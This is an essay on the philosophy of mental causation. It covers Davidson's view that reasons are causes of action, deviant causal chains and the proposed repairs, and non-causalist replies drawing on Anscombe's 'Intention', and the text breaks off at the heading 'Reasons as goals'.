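# Mental causation: whether mental states cause behaviour, and whether reasons are causes of action

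## Actions, bodily movements and the mental states behind them

In philosophy, mental causation occurs when a mental state or event causes something, as when a woman at a kerb wants a taxi, sees one coming and raises her arm to hail it. The term also covers thoughts that lead to further thoughts, as in planning or working out a sum, but most of the argument concerns mental states with bodily effects. Such cases are common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of waving to a friend because one wishes to greet her. It is hard to explain how wanting a taxi can raise an arm, given that nerves and muscles raise it too, and to settle whether "because she wanted a taxi" names a cause of what the woman did.

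In ordinary speech, we don't distinguish between her arm rising at the kerb and her raising it. The arm's rising is a bodily movement, a change in the position of a body or its parts, whatever caused it. Her arm would also have risen if a reflex had lifted it or if a passer-by had taken her wrist and lifted it, but in neither case would she have raised it. Raising it is behaviour, something that a creature or system does. A spider crossing a table behaves in this sense because it directs its own legs, though it presumably doesn't think about why it is crossing.

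An action is behaviour that is intentional under at least one description. The same behaviour can usually be described in several ways. Suppose the woman raises her arm, hails a taxi and startles a pigeon, the first two intentionally and the third without noticing. Her behaviour is an action because it is intentional under the first two descriptions. However, not every intended movement is an action. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes an agent who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. The left arm goes where she intends, but its movement is only an effect of something else she does, as a bulb's lighting up is an effect of flipping a switch. So a movement can have an intention behind it, and even be guided by that intention, without being an action.

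### What an action is

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in a book published in 1953, asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Many philosophers have taken him to be asking what must be added to a movement to make it an action. According to Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, plausible answers since the 1950s have been broadly causal, but the most obvious one, that an intention caused the movement, is too simple. Zárdai, in *Agents in Movement*, thinks the usual reading gets Wittgenstein backwards, and that he meant to ridicule the search for something mental that turns a movement into an action. The dispute matters beyond the interpretation of Wittgenstein because the subtraction makes sense only if raising an arm has simpler, separable parts, and some philosophers deny that it does.

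The most widely held view is that an action is a bodily movement with the right cause. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held some version of it, with a desire or an act of will as the cause. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who gave the causal theory its modern form, took the cause to be a desire and a belief, and many of his successors prefer an intention. On this view, an arm rising to hail a taxi and an arm rising in a reflex may be exactly alike as movements and differ only in their causes. When a woman raises her arm to hail a taxi, her raising it is the same event as its rising from the right cause, and her hailing the taxi is that event under another description. Davidson concluded, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes, that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

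Why take actions to be events in the first place? Davidson had an argument from grammar. If the woman raised her arm quickly at noon, it follows that she raised it quickly, and it follows from that that she raised it. Everyone sees this, but it is hard to capture in logic if "raised quickly at noon" is a single unbreakable predicate. Davidson's remedy was to read the sentence as a claim that a certain event occurred, with a list of things true of it. In a form now common in linguistics:

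∃x (Raising(x) ∧ By(x, the woman) ∧ Object(x, her arm) ∧ Quick(x) ∧ Time(x, noon))

This means that there is an x such that x is a raising, x is by the woman, and so on. Dropping an adverb removes one item from the list, which is always a valid inference.

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, reply that the argument shows at most that talk about actions involves events. The event could be the arm's rising. They hold that the action is the agent's causing of that event, and that a causing is not itself an event. They rely on the fact that "move" has a transitive form ("she moved her arm") and an intransitive one ("her arm moved"), so "a movement of her arm" can refer either to what she did or to the result.

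Alvarez and Hyman think this ambiguity misled earlier defenders of agent causation, who said that agents cause their own actions. If an agent's causing of her action is itself an action, that claim leads to a regress, because she must cause that further action too, and so on. Raising an arm once would then take infinitely many actions. If her causing of the action is not itself an action, we need a principle for deciding which causings are actions, and Alvarez and Hyman find none. They avoid the regress by holding that the agent causes only the arm's rising, which they call the result of her action, and not the action itself.

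Zárdai raises an objection of Davidson's to this view, that if the causing is merely a relation between a woman and an event, it is still unclear what made her arm go up. In a 1980 book, Jennifer Hornsby answered that the action is a mental event of trying, which causes the arm to rise. Zárdai objects that nobody would then ever see anyone act, since only the results of actions would be visible. Hornsby later gave up the view.

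Other philosophers regard an action as a process with the movement as its last part. Rowland Stout compares it to the sea washing away a sandcastle. The collapse is part of the washing away, not a later effect of it, and in the same way the arm's rising is part of the process of raising it. Fred Dretske also took behaviour to be a process, the causing of a movement by some state inside the creature. Unfinished actions support this view. If the taxi turns off when the woman's arm is at shoulder height, she was raising her arm but never raised it. The raising could also have sped up or slowed down on the way, which a completed event cannot do. Defenders of this view still need to explain how the process relates to the completed event that exists once the arm is up.

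What we take an action to be affects what we need to explain. If the action is the bodily movement, then whatever explains the movement also explains the action. If the action is the causing of the movement, or a process that includes the movement's cause, we could know exactly why a person's arm went up and still wonder why she raised it.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons

On the everyday picture, the mental states behind the raised arm are a belief that a taxi is coming, a desire to get home and an intention to hail the taxi. Each has content, meaning that it is about something or represents something. The content of the belief is that a taxi is coming, so the belief is false if the car is a private one with a sign on its roof. A desire is not true or false, but events may satisfy or frustrate it.

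Intentions differ from beliefs and desires because they settle what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this point of Michael Bratman's with someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a dentist, but who will not set off for the dentist until she intends to go. Similarly, the woman at the kerb might want to be home and know that a taxi would take her there, but go on standing there, wondering whether to walk.

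Philosophers use the word "reason" for several things. A normative reason counts in favour of acting, whether or not the agent heeds it. If the last bus has gone, that is a reason for the woman to take a taxi, even if she is still waiting for the bus. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts. One consideration can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce obesity in children, which both counts in favour of the tax and motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax.

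The fact that explains an action may also differ from the agent's motivating reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the killing is explained by the fact that he believes she has. Similarly, if the car with the sign was not a taxi, the motivating reason of the woman at the kerb was still that a taxi was coming, but the fact that she believed this explains why she raised her arm.

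Most philosophers of action took motivating reasons to be mental states until about the end of the twentieth century, but this is now a minority view. The standard example of such a reason is Davidson's "primary reason", which consists of a pro-attitude (roughly, a desire) and a belief. Critics of the view observe that someone deciding what to do thinks about things in the world, such as a taxi, and hardly ever about her own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy added that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are facts, or at least things that could be the case, whereas mental states are neither. Defenders answer that acting for a good reason only requires a mental state that has that reason as its content.

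The alternatives also have problems. If motivating reasons are facts, then the woman who waved at a private car had only an apparent reason. If they are propositions, true or false, it must be possible to say "her reason was that a taxi was coming, but no taxi was coming", and Peter Unger found such sentences inconsistent. Some of this dispute is about words, but it still matters for causation. A belief is a state of a particular person, it begins and ends, and it seems like the sort of thing that could cause an arm to move. The consideration that a taxi is coming seems a much less likely cause, especially when no taxi is coming.

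### How mental states might depend on physical ones

An event is a particular happening with a time and a place, such as this arm's rising at this kerb. A property is repeatable, so a pumpkin and a squash can both be orange. Causes seem to have their effects in virtue of some of their properties and not others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, a square paperweight leaves a dent in soft clay. Its shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour makes no difference. If the woman's wanting a taxi is an event in her brain, that event has electrical and chemical properties as well as the property of being a desire for a taxi. One can agree that the event caused her arm to rise and still ask which of these properties mattered.

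The claim that her desire is a brain event is about a particular, or "token". Token identity is the thesis that each mental event is a physical event. Type identity is the stronger thesis that each mental kind is a physical kind, so that wanting a taxi is the same sort of brain state in everyone who wants one. Taxis illustrate the difference, because every taxi is a physical object but no single mechanical design makes them all taxis. Some run on diesel, some run on batteries, and some used to be pulled by horses.

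Desires and pains may be multiply realizable, meaning that different physical states can constitute the same kind of mental state in different creatures, or in the same creature at different times. An octopus's nervous system is very different from a human's, so if octopuses can feel pain, it is hard to identify pain with any single kind of human neural activity. This counts against type identity but not token identity, since each pain an octopus feels could still be a physical event in that octopus. The strength of this objection depends on whether the underlying physical states differ in kind or only in detail.

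Supervenience is a weaker relation than identity. Mental properties supervene on physical ones when there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. In the same sense, a picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, because the picture cannot change unless some pixel changes, although a pixel or two could change and the picture would still show the same face. Supervenience does not by itself explain why this dependence holds or specify how much of the physical world mental properties depend on. According to *Psychological Explanation and Behavior Broadly Conceived* (1997), behaviour supervenes on more than the physical properties of the motions that compose it, because its goal depends partly on history. Two people could then move their arms in the same way, one to hail a taxi and the other to ease a stiff shoulder.

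### The two questions

One of the two questions is whether mental states cause behaviour in a physical world. In 1643 Princess Elizabeth of Bohemia put an early form of it to Descartes, who held that minds are immaterial and take up no space. She wrote that things move when something pushes them and that pushing requires contact, and she asked how a soul could push anything. Most philosophers today reject immaterial minds, and if the woman's desire is an event in her brain, its power to move her arm is no more puzzling than that of any other brain event. The difficulty now concerns mental properties. Nerve signals and muscle contractions seem enough to raise the arm, so it is unclear whether it made any difference that one of the events behind them was a desire for a taxi.

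The other question is whether reasons explain actions by causing them. "She raised her arm because she wanted a taxi" has the same grammar as "the window broke because a stone hit it". The first sentence may also give a cause, or it may instead explain her action by describing what she was trying to do.

Suppose mental states do cause behaviour, and a woman's desire for a taxi caused her arm to rise. A stranger asks why she raised it, and she replies that she wanted a taxi. Two philosophers who agree about the cause can still disagree about her reply. One takes it to report that cause. The other takes it to give the purpose of her action, which he thinks explains the action whatever went on in her nerves. Mental states can also affect behaviour without being anybody's reason for it. If she is anxious about the time, her arm may go up faster than usual, but she would not cite the anxiety as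 her reason for raising it. Now suppose mental states do not cause behaviour. Davidson and Alfred Mele, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hold that psychological explanation depends on mental causation, so for them the everyday explanation of her action would fail. Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon disagree, and could keep that explanation.

If what the woman wants and decides has no effect on what her body does, it is hard to see how anyone could hold her responsible for it. Whether her reasons are causes also affects what counts as evidence of why she acted, and how far knowing her beliefs and desires helps predict what she will do next.

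## The view that reasons are causes of action

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite his decision as the cause of his kneeling. Davidson broke this consensus with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", first published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). The paper grew out of a dissertation he was supervising. Lepore and Ludwig relate in *Davidson* that the student, Daniel Bennett, had spent a year in England with Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire, two leading opponents of the causal view, and that reading Bennett's work convinced Davidson that Anscombe and Hampshire were wrong. Causalism, the view that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind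 of causal explanation, soon became the orthodoxy.

### The primary reason

Someone who acts for a reason sees something in her action that she wants or values, or thinks she ought to do it. Davidson's term for her reason is a primary reason, which consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman at the kerb has a pro-attitude towards actions that will stop a taxi, and she believes that raising her arm is one of them. When she explains herself she mentions only the taxi, because the rest is obvious.

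Davidson used "pro-attitude" very broadly, to cover moral principles, economic prejudices and sudden urges as well as ordinary wants. An agent can have a pro-attitude towards an action without thinking well of it. In Davidson's example, a man could have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and not believe it was worth doing, even as he drank it. Explanations that mention emotions also depend on a primary reason. Claustrophobia explains why a man left a party, since people want to get away from what they fear.

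A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. But if flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, it seems to follow that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, which is absurd. Davidson therefore requires the belief in a primary reason to be about the action under a particular description. The man must believe that his action, described as flipping the switch, has the property he favours, and he has no such belief about the action when it is described as alerting a prowler.

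The desire has to be general too. The man wants to turn on the light, and he could do that with his left hand, his elbow or a stick. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, connects this generality with causation. A desire about one particular flipping of the switch could not cause that flipping, because the desire could not exist until the flipping had begun.

### The argument from two reasons

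Davidson's opponents could accept everything so far and still deny that the primary reason is a cause. He replies that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason.

Suppose the woman at the kerb also has a stiff shoulder. She wants to stop a taxi and to ease her shoulder, and she believes that raising her arm will do both. She raises it only to stop the taxi, although her shoulder feels better afterwards. Each desire, together with the matching belief, shows why raising her arm seemed in some way worthwhile to her. If a reason explains an action just by showing this, then her desire to ease her shoulder explains what she did as well as her desire for a taxi does. But it is false that she raised her arm because she wanted to ease her shoulder. According to Davidson, the difference is that her desire for a taxi caused her to raise her arm and her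 desire to ease her shoulder did not.

Melden, whose book *Free Action* was one of Davidson's targets, thought that we understand an action by seeing it in its setting. When a driver approaching a turning raises his arm, for example, we understand what he did once we see that he was signalling. Davidson agreed that a reason redescribes an action and fits it into a pattern. But calling an injury a burn also redescribes it, and does so by citing its cause. The setting also doesn't explain why the driver raised his arm. He might know that he ought to signal, know how, and raise his arm at the right moment, but do it to wave to a friend on the pavement.

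This is a strong argument, but it depends on there being no other way to distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, thinks that the lack of an alternative is the main support for Davidson's claim, and Davidson himself offered the causal account as the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), a dissertation, contends that the argument is more complicated in structure than most readers suppose and that it fails. Saying that one of her reasons was the cause also doesn't settle which one was. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, complains that Davidson picks the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and calls it the cause, without locating it among the physical causes of the movement. That is a fair complaint about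 method, but it doesn't refute the argument, which needs only a difference between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had, however hard it is to find out which is which.

### The objections Davidson answered

One objection was that wants and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. A woman may have wanted for an hour to be at home, so her wanting it doesn't seem to explain why her arm went up when it did. Davidson replied that we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack. He conceded that there must also have been an event, since a cracked plate can sit on a shelf for years without breaking, but he said that this event could be the beginning of a state. For example, a driver who has wanted all along to arrive safely raises his arm to signal when he notices his turn coming up. Melden had demanded an event common to every case of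 intentionally raising an arm. Davidson answered that there need not be one, just as no single kind of event causes every bridge collapse.

The reply fits the driver better than it fits someone lying in bed. *How Do We Ever Get Up?* (Keil 2001) discusses William James's description of waking on a freezing morning. You have already resolved to get up, but you go on lying there. Then you find that you have got up, and all that seems to have changed is that you stopped thinking about the cold. Davidson could insist that some event made you get up, just as we are sure that something made a bridge collapse before we know what it was. But that wouldn't show that the cause was the onset of your reason. Keil nevertheless sides with the causalist here. He thinks the puzzle comes from expecting a cause to guarantee its effect, when something could always interfere, even with a stone thrown at a window.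 If a cause need only be something without which the effect would not have occurred, your wanting to get up can still be a cause of your getting up.

The most prominent objection of the period was the logical connection argument. According to this argument, cause and effect must be logically distinct, but a reason and the action it explains seem to be connected in meaning, so reasons cannot be causes. In one version, giving a reason only redescribes the action, so there is only one event, and causation requires two. But we can describe an event by its cause without treating the two as the same event. Speaks gives the example of a patient's pain, which can be described as the event caused by the dentist's drilling even though the pain is not the drilling.

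The version about meaning needs a different answer. Suppose that A caused B. Then we can describe A as "the cause of B" and say "the cause of B caused B", which is true by virtue of its meaning. A still caused B. In Davidson's view, whether a causal statement is true depends on which events it is about, and whether it is a truth of logic depends on how we describe them.

This defeats the argument as its defenders stated it, but it doesn't yet show that mentioning a desire explains anything. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true but doesn't explain the fire. Davidson therefore argued that if wanting to turn on the light just meant being disposed to do whatever one thought would turn it on, citing the want would be like saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble, which explains a little, but not much. He held that desires are more than this because they also show themselves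 in feelings and in actions that they are not reasons for. A desire for a taxi, for instance, might make the woman look up hopefully at every passing car. This seems right about most desires, but it is less convincing about a sudden urge to do something, which may show itself only in the action itself.

Another objection was that causal claims imply general laws, while explanations by reasons do not. If a stone broke a window, then presumably similar stones break similar windows in similar conditions. But H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré pointed out that we say someone did something because she was threatened without implying that she would do it again if threatened again. Davidson thought it hopeless to answer this objection by refining our rough laws about threats. A reason that looks decisive afterwards was often only one of many considerations at the time, and a law that predicted her choice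 would have to include the relative weight of each.

Davidson's own answer was that a causal claim requires a law to exist, but the law need not be stated in the same terms as the claim. Suppose that the hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. The laws that cover reasons and actions may likewise use only neurological, chemical or physical terms. Davidson later based anomalous monism, his theory of how mental events relate to physical ones, on this point.

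Davidson's hurricane example supports his critics almost as much as it supports him. Being reported on page 5 had nothing to do with the damage the hurricane did. If the law that covers the rising of the woman's arm refers only to neurons, then perhaps being a desire for a taxi had nothing to do with her arm rising. Davidson distinguished whether one event caused another from whether a description of the cause explains the effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates this with Jack, who wakes Jill by coming into the room. "Jack's walking" and "Jack's stomping" may refer to the same event, but only the second description explains why she woke. Causalists need "she wanted a taxi" to explain the woman's action in the same way, and the reply about laws doesn't show that it does. Much of the later criticism began with this problem. Murray (1995), in *Is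 Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?*, describes "a small industry" of criticism concerned with what kind of causal connection Davidson's theory leaves between reasons and actions.

The last objection was about self-knowledge. The woman knows why she raised her arm without watching herself or collecting evidence, and we don't usually learn about causes in that way. Davidson replied that people can be wrong about their reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which desire made him do it, especially if he would prefer it to be the kinder one. Davidson also argued that to know one thing caused another, we need only know that some law covers them, and a single instance may persuade us of that. Speaks finds this inadequate because it shows that reasons known without observation can be causes, but not how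 anyone could know without evidence which of her desires caused her to act. He is right about that, but if reasons are not causes, Davidson's opponents have to explain what Charles's poisoner is wrong about.

### Deviant causal chains

In 1963 Davidson claimed only that acting for a reason requires a primary reason that causes the action. He noted that these conditions might not be sufficient, but he expected that someone could supply what was missing. By 1973, when he published "Freedom to Act", he had given up hope of completing them because of cases such as the following.

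A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, and the other man falls. The climber had a primary reason for loosening his hold, and it caused his hold to loosen, but he didn't loosen it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

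Bennett, the student whose dissertation got Davidson thinking about action, gave another case. A man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The shooter wanted to kill the victim and believed that shooting him would do it, and his shot did lead to the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

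In the wild pigs case, the gunman intentionally pulls the trigger and shoots at his victim, and things go wrong only afterwards. The climber does nothing intentionally, because things go wrong between his mental states and the movement of his hands. Keil follows John Bishop in calling the climber's case basic deviance and the gunman's nonbasic deviance. Nonbasic deviance can also occur inside the agent's body. In Ralf Stoecker's example, a man with nausea injects himself with a useless drug and hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, which cures him. Everything that goes wrong happens inside his body, but it happens after he has acted, so the deviance is nonbasic.

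Replacing the want and the belief with an intention does not help. Keil observes that the climber could form an intention to let go immediately, and that having formed it could unnerve him.

The climber example also limits what the argument from two reasons can establish. Davidson brought in causation to explain the "because" in "she raised her arm because she wanted a taxi". But the climber's hold loosened because he wanted to be rid of the weight, and that was not his reason for loosening it, since he did not loosen it intentionally. So even if reasons must be causes, acting for a reason requires more than the reason causing the behaviour. In 1978 Davidson could say only that an intentional action is one that the right attitudes cause "in the right way", an account he called incomplete and unsatisfactory.

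### Attempts at a repair

One repair is to require that things go according to the agent's plan. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. This rules out the case of the pigs, because the gunman reasoned that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and it didn't. It doesn't rule out the case of the climber, because if he had a plan at all, it was to loosen his hold and let the man drop, and that is what happened. Another difficulty is that nothing ever goes exactly according to plan. Keil compares a plan to a novel. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, and there is no fact of the matter. A plan likewise leaves out most of what will happen, so many surprises neither fit it nor contradict it. If a gust of wind helps me hammer in a nail, we need some way to decide how much help is too much,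 and my plan doesn't provide one.

Myles Brand proposed proximate causation, the requirement that nothing come between the mental state and the start of the bodily process that moves the limb. This excludes the climber, whose nervousness comes in between, but not the gunman, whose decision to shoot may have led directly to the movement of his finger. Keil thinks the requirement excludes too much, because many plainly intentional actions involve a gap between the mental state and the movement. In his earlier paper he also asked which mental state could qualify. An intention is one candidate, but people sometimes have intentions without acting on them. Defining the state as whatever immediately causes the action does not identify it. It also seems possible for an intention to cause a twitch directly, which would satisfy Brand's requirement without being an action.

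Other philosophers have required the intention to guide the movement throughout. John Searle held that the intention's content must be continuously effective. When the woman raises her arm, her intention keeps it moving and would correct it if someone jogged her elbow, whereas the climber's intention, if he has one, only sets off his nerves. The requirement therefore gives the right result for the climber, but it is too strong if it also applies to what happens after the movement. Even an expert marksman cannot guide the bullet once it has left the gun, as Keil points out, but he can still kill intentionally.

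Guidance raises a further problem for causalists because it isn't clear who or what does the guiding. If the agent does it, causalists have explained action by appealing to something the agent does. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci argues that they should give up their theory and define action by control instead. He uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill who is content with his speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver guides the car because he is ready to intervene, whatever caused it to move. Di Nucci argues that if an action requires control as well as a suitable cause, its causal history cannot be all that makes it an action. He concedes that causalists may find a way to include control in their theory. For example, they could treat the driver's readiness to brake as a causal fact about him, explained in part by his intention to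 get down the hill safely. Alfred Mele takes a similar approach, imagining agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. If an unnerved climber of this kind dropped his partner, he would not have done so by any action of his. Mele leaves open whether human beings are built this way, which is a question for physiology.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop proposed instead that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention. If the woman had intended to raise her arm a little higher or more slowly, it would have gone up higher or more slowly. If the climber had intended to loosen his hold gradually, or with only one hand, his nervousness would still have produced the same slackening. The proposal therefore doesn't count his loosening as intentional, and it doesn't need to mention control. Keil objects that it uses more than Davidson allowed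 himself, because Davidson held that causation relates two events however we describe them, and here the content of one of them matters. He adds that no agent could know beforehand what would have happened if she had intended something else. Neither objection seems fatal, because causalists don't have to accept Davidson's account of causation, and the conditions that make an action intentional need not be ones the agent can check in advance. A harder case for the proposal is a surgeon who reads a patient's intentions off a monitor and moves the patient's arm to match. The arm is perfectly sensitive to what the patient intends, but it is at least doubtful that the patient is moving it. The proposal doesn't exclude the case of the pigs either, since the gunman's trigger finger did just what he intended.

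The most promising approach is to combine these repairs. In one combination, which Speaks describes, the agent must guide the movement, and whatever follows must happen according to her plan. These conditions cover the climber and the gunman, but they may still miss what Mele calls tertiary waywardness, in which the agent succeeds through a mistake about the facts. Suppose a man hands a letter for Mr Brown to someone he thinks is Brown's secretary but who is actually Brown. Every link in the causal chain works normally, but it's unclear whether the man intentionally handed the letter to Brown.

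Davidson thought that a complete repair would be a mistake. A full statement of the right way for reasons to cause actions would imply that whenever certain conditions hold, an agent performs an action of a certain kind. That would be a strict law connecting the mental with the physical, and he had separate arguments that no such laws exist. But he may have been asking for too much. We don't need to be able to predict when people will let go to know how the climber differs from a man who lets go on purpose. Hunter suggests a simpler answer that Davidson could have given but didn't. On Hunter's reading, Davidson held that someone who acts intentionally is aware of what she is doing, and the climber has no such awareness of letting go, because he isn't doing it.

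### Whether the agent disappears

Some philosophers object that causalism leaves out the agent. If the woman's desire and belief cause her arm to rise, she herself seems to have nothing left to do. In the book Davidson was answering, Melden wrote that someone whose desires merely cause her movements is the "helpless victim" of what goes on inside her. Frankfurt, whom Hunter quotes, made the related complaint that causal theories distinguish actions from mere happenings by earlier events rather than by anything going on while the agent acts.

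Davidson replied that Melden was assuming that every cause needs a causer. On that assumption, if we say that the woman caused her own action, we face the regress that Alvarez and Hyman set out to avoid, and if we say that something else caused it, she seems to be a victim. Davidson thought that some causes have no agent behind them, including a person's own beliefs and desires, which are both her reasons and causes of what she does. When they cause her arm to rise, nothing has happened to her against her will. She has raised her arm, and her raising it consists in her beliefs and desires causing it to rise.

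Causalists can add that putting the agent back as a separate cause would explain less. The woman had been standing at the kerb for ten minutes before she raised her arm. C. D. Broad asked how something that was there all along could determine when an event happens, and Keil thinks nobody has answered him. The woman's noticing the taxi does explain the timing. Keil also points out that causalists can accept that people bring things about. They deny only that doing so is the same as causing them in the sense in which one event causes another.

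This is a good answer to Melden's claim that causes turn people into victims, but it is incomplete. The climber's own desire and belief caused his hands to open, and he was a victim of them. Davidson therefore has to say that a person acts when her reasons cause her movements in the right way, not whenever they cause them. If causalists can explain what the right way is by appealing to the sensitivity of her movements to her intentions, they have also explained what it is for her to raise her arm. But if they can explain it only by saying that she was in control, they still have to explain what she contributed.

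## The view that reasons explain action without causing it

Non-causalists hold that a woman's wanting a taxi can explain why she raised her arm without causing her to raise it. They differ over how much they need to deny. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* distinguishes three claims in Davidson's causalism. The weakest is that our reasons cause our actions. A stronger claim is that a reason is the one we acted on because it caused the action. The strongest is that when we explain an action by a reason, we mean that the reason caused it. George Wilson, who published a teleological account of action in 1989, mainly attacked the strongest claim and allowed that reasons might still be causes. Scott Sehon rejects all three. Someone who rejects all three can still believe that mental states cause some behaviour, such as a blush or a startled jump, because the claims concern only reasons.

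Non-causalists have to meet Davidson's challenge. Suppose a woman wants a taxi and also wants to ease her stiff shoulder, and she raises her arm because she wants a taxi. Non-causalists have to explain what makes that desire the reason she acted on if it did not cause her to raise her arm.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Much of the later non-causalist work starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In this sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting (Frey 2023). If a stranger asks a woman why her arm is up, she can answer that she is stopping a taxi. If her arm had jerked because a doctor tapped it, she would reject the question. The answer "for no particular reason" accepts the question without supplying a reason, but Anscombe thought there would be no intentional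 action if people only ever gave that answer.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down on the handle of a pump. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is filling the tank that supplies a house. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is poisoning the people who live there, since he knows there is poison in the water. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that an answer of this kind is often a further description of the same action. So the man's one action has four descriptions, and his answers order them, each a means to the next. He is also casting a shadow on the grass, but that description isn't part of the series because it doesn't answer any of the questions.

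Davidson agreed that one action can have many descriptions, but he thought that redescribing an action left out why the person did it. For Anscombe, we explain the man's pumping by showing where it belongs in the series. Moving his arm is part of filling the tank, which he is still doing, so the filling is not an earlier event that set his arm moving. Michael Thompson and others have since developed this idea into naive action theory. Someone who asks "Why are you starting the car?" may hear "Because I'm visiting grandma", and the visit has barely begun, so it can't have caused the driver to start the car. A causalist can reply that the answer is short for "Because I intend to visit grandma", and that the driver had this intention before she touched the key. Causalists can give this reply in almost every such case, so the order among descriptions doesn't refute causalism, but it does show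 that people can explain their actions without mentioning anything that happened earlier.

Anscombe did not deny that there are mental causes. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, notes that she contrasted them with motives. Suppose a car horn startles a woman and she drops her phone. Hearing the horn caused her to drop it but was not her reason for dropping it.

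### Practical knowledge

Kietzmann finds an answer to Davidson's challenge in what Anscombe called practical knowledge. This is a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, and why, which she has without observation or inference. The man at the pump doesn't need to watch his arm to know that he is pumping.

Practical knowledge also differs from other knowledge in what counts as a mistake. If a clerk is writing "Thursday" and an onlooker thinks he is writing "Tuesday", the onlooker's belief is wrong. But if the clerk himself thinks he is writing "Tuesday" and writes "Thursday", Anscombe would say the mistake is in what he wrote. Ozaltun argues that Anscombe still meant practical knowledge to cover what actually happens, not just what the person is trying to do.

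According to Kietzmann, the reason for which someone acts is the reason that figures in her practical knowledge. The woman knows that she is raising her arm to stop a taxi. She may also know that raising it would ease her shoulder, but she doesn't know herself to be raising it for that purpose. Anscombe borrowed from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", but she mainly meant a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. The woman's knowledge makes the rising of her arm a case of hailing a taxi, and it doesn't have to come first and set the arm moving. Anscombe's interpreters disagree about whether practical knowledge must also set the action going. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya think it must, and if they are right, Kietzmann's account does bring back an ordinary cause.

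Davidson offered a counterexample to the claim that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Thompson replies that practical knowledge concerns an action in progress. A man who can check the bottom sheet and press again is still making ten copies, even if the first attempt fails. This reply doesn't cover cases that allow only one attempt. Kietzmann considers these marginal, though examples such as penalty kicks suggest they may not be. The counterexample hardly matters to Davidson's challenge, however, because the man knows why he is pressing so hard even if he doesn't know whether he is making ten copies.

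Self-deception is more damaging to this view. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her, but his real motive is to appear generous. His supposed practical knowledge picks out the wrong reason, whereas a causalist can say that his desire to appear generous moved him.

Kietzmann handles this case with an idea from the later work of the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. An outsider may understand Adrian better than Adrian does, because an explanation based on vanity fits better with his character and the rest of his life. Von Wright held that the reason someone acted on is the one that best helps us understand the action, and that agreement between the agent and those interpreting him guarantees that the explanation is true. On this view, the agreement doesn't rest on a hidden causal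 fact. If Adrian comes to agree with us, perhaps after therapy, he has connected facts he already knew in a new way. Kietzmann adds that we never look for causes when deciding why someone acted, and that even Davidson's account of how we interpret people doesn't appeal to them.

This point, like Keil's complaint about Davidson, concerns how we find out someone's reason, not what makes it her reason. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since Adrian and all his friends could settle on the flattering story even if it were false. Capraru makes a similar complaint about Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro, who hold that the reason that explains an action is the one that makes the most sense of it. Two people with different information might find different motives for the same crime, and it would be unjust for the verdict to depend on which of them we asked.

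### Reasons as goals

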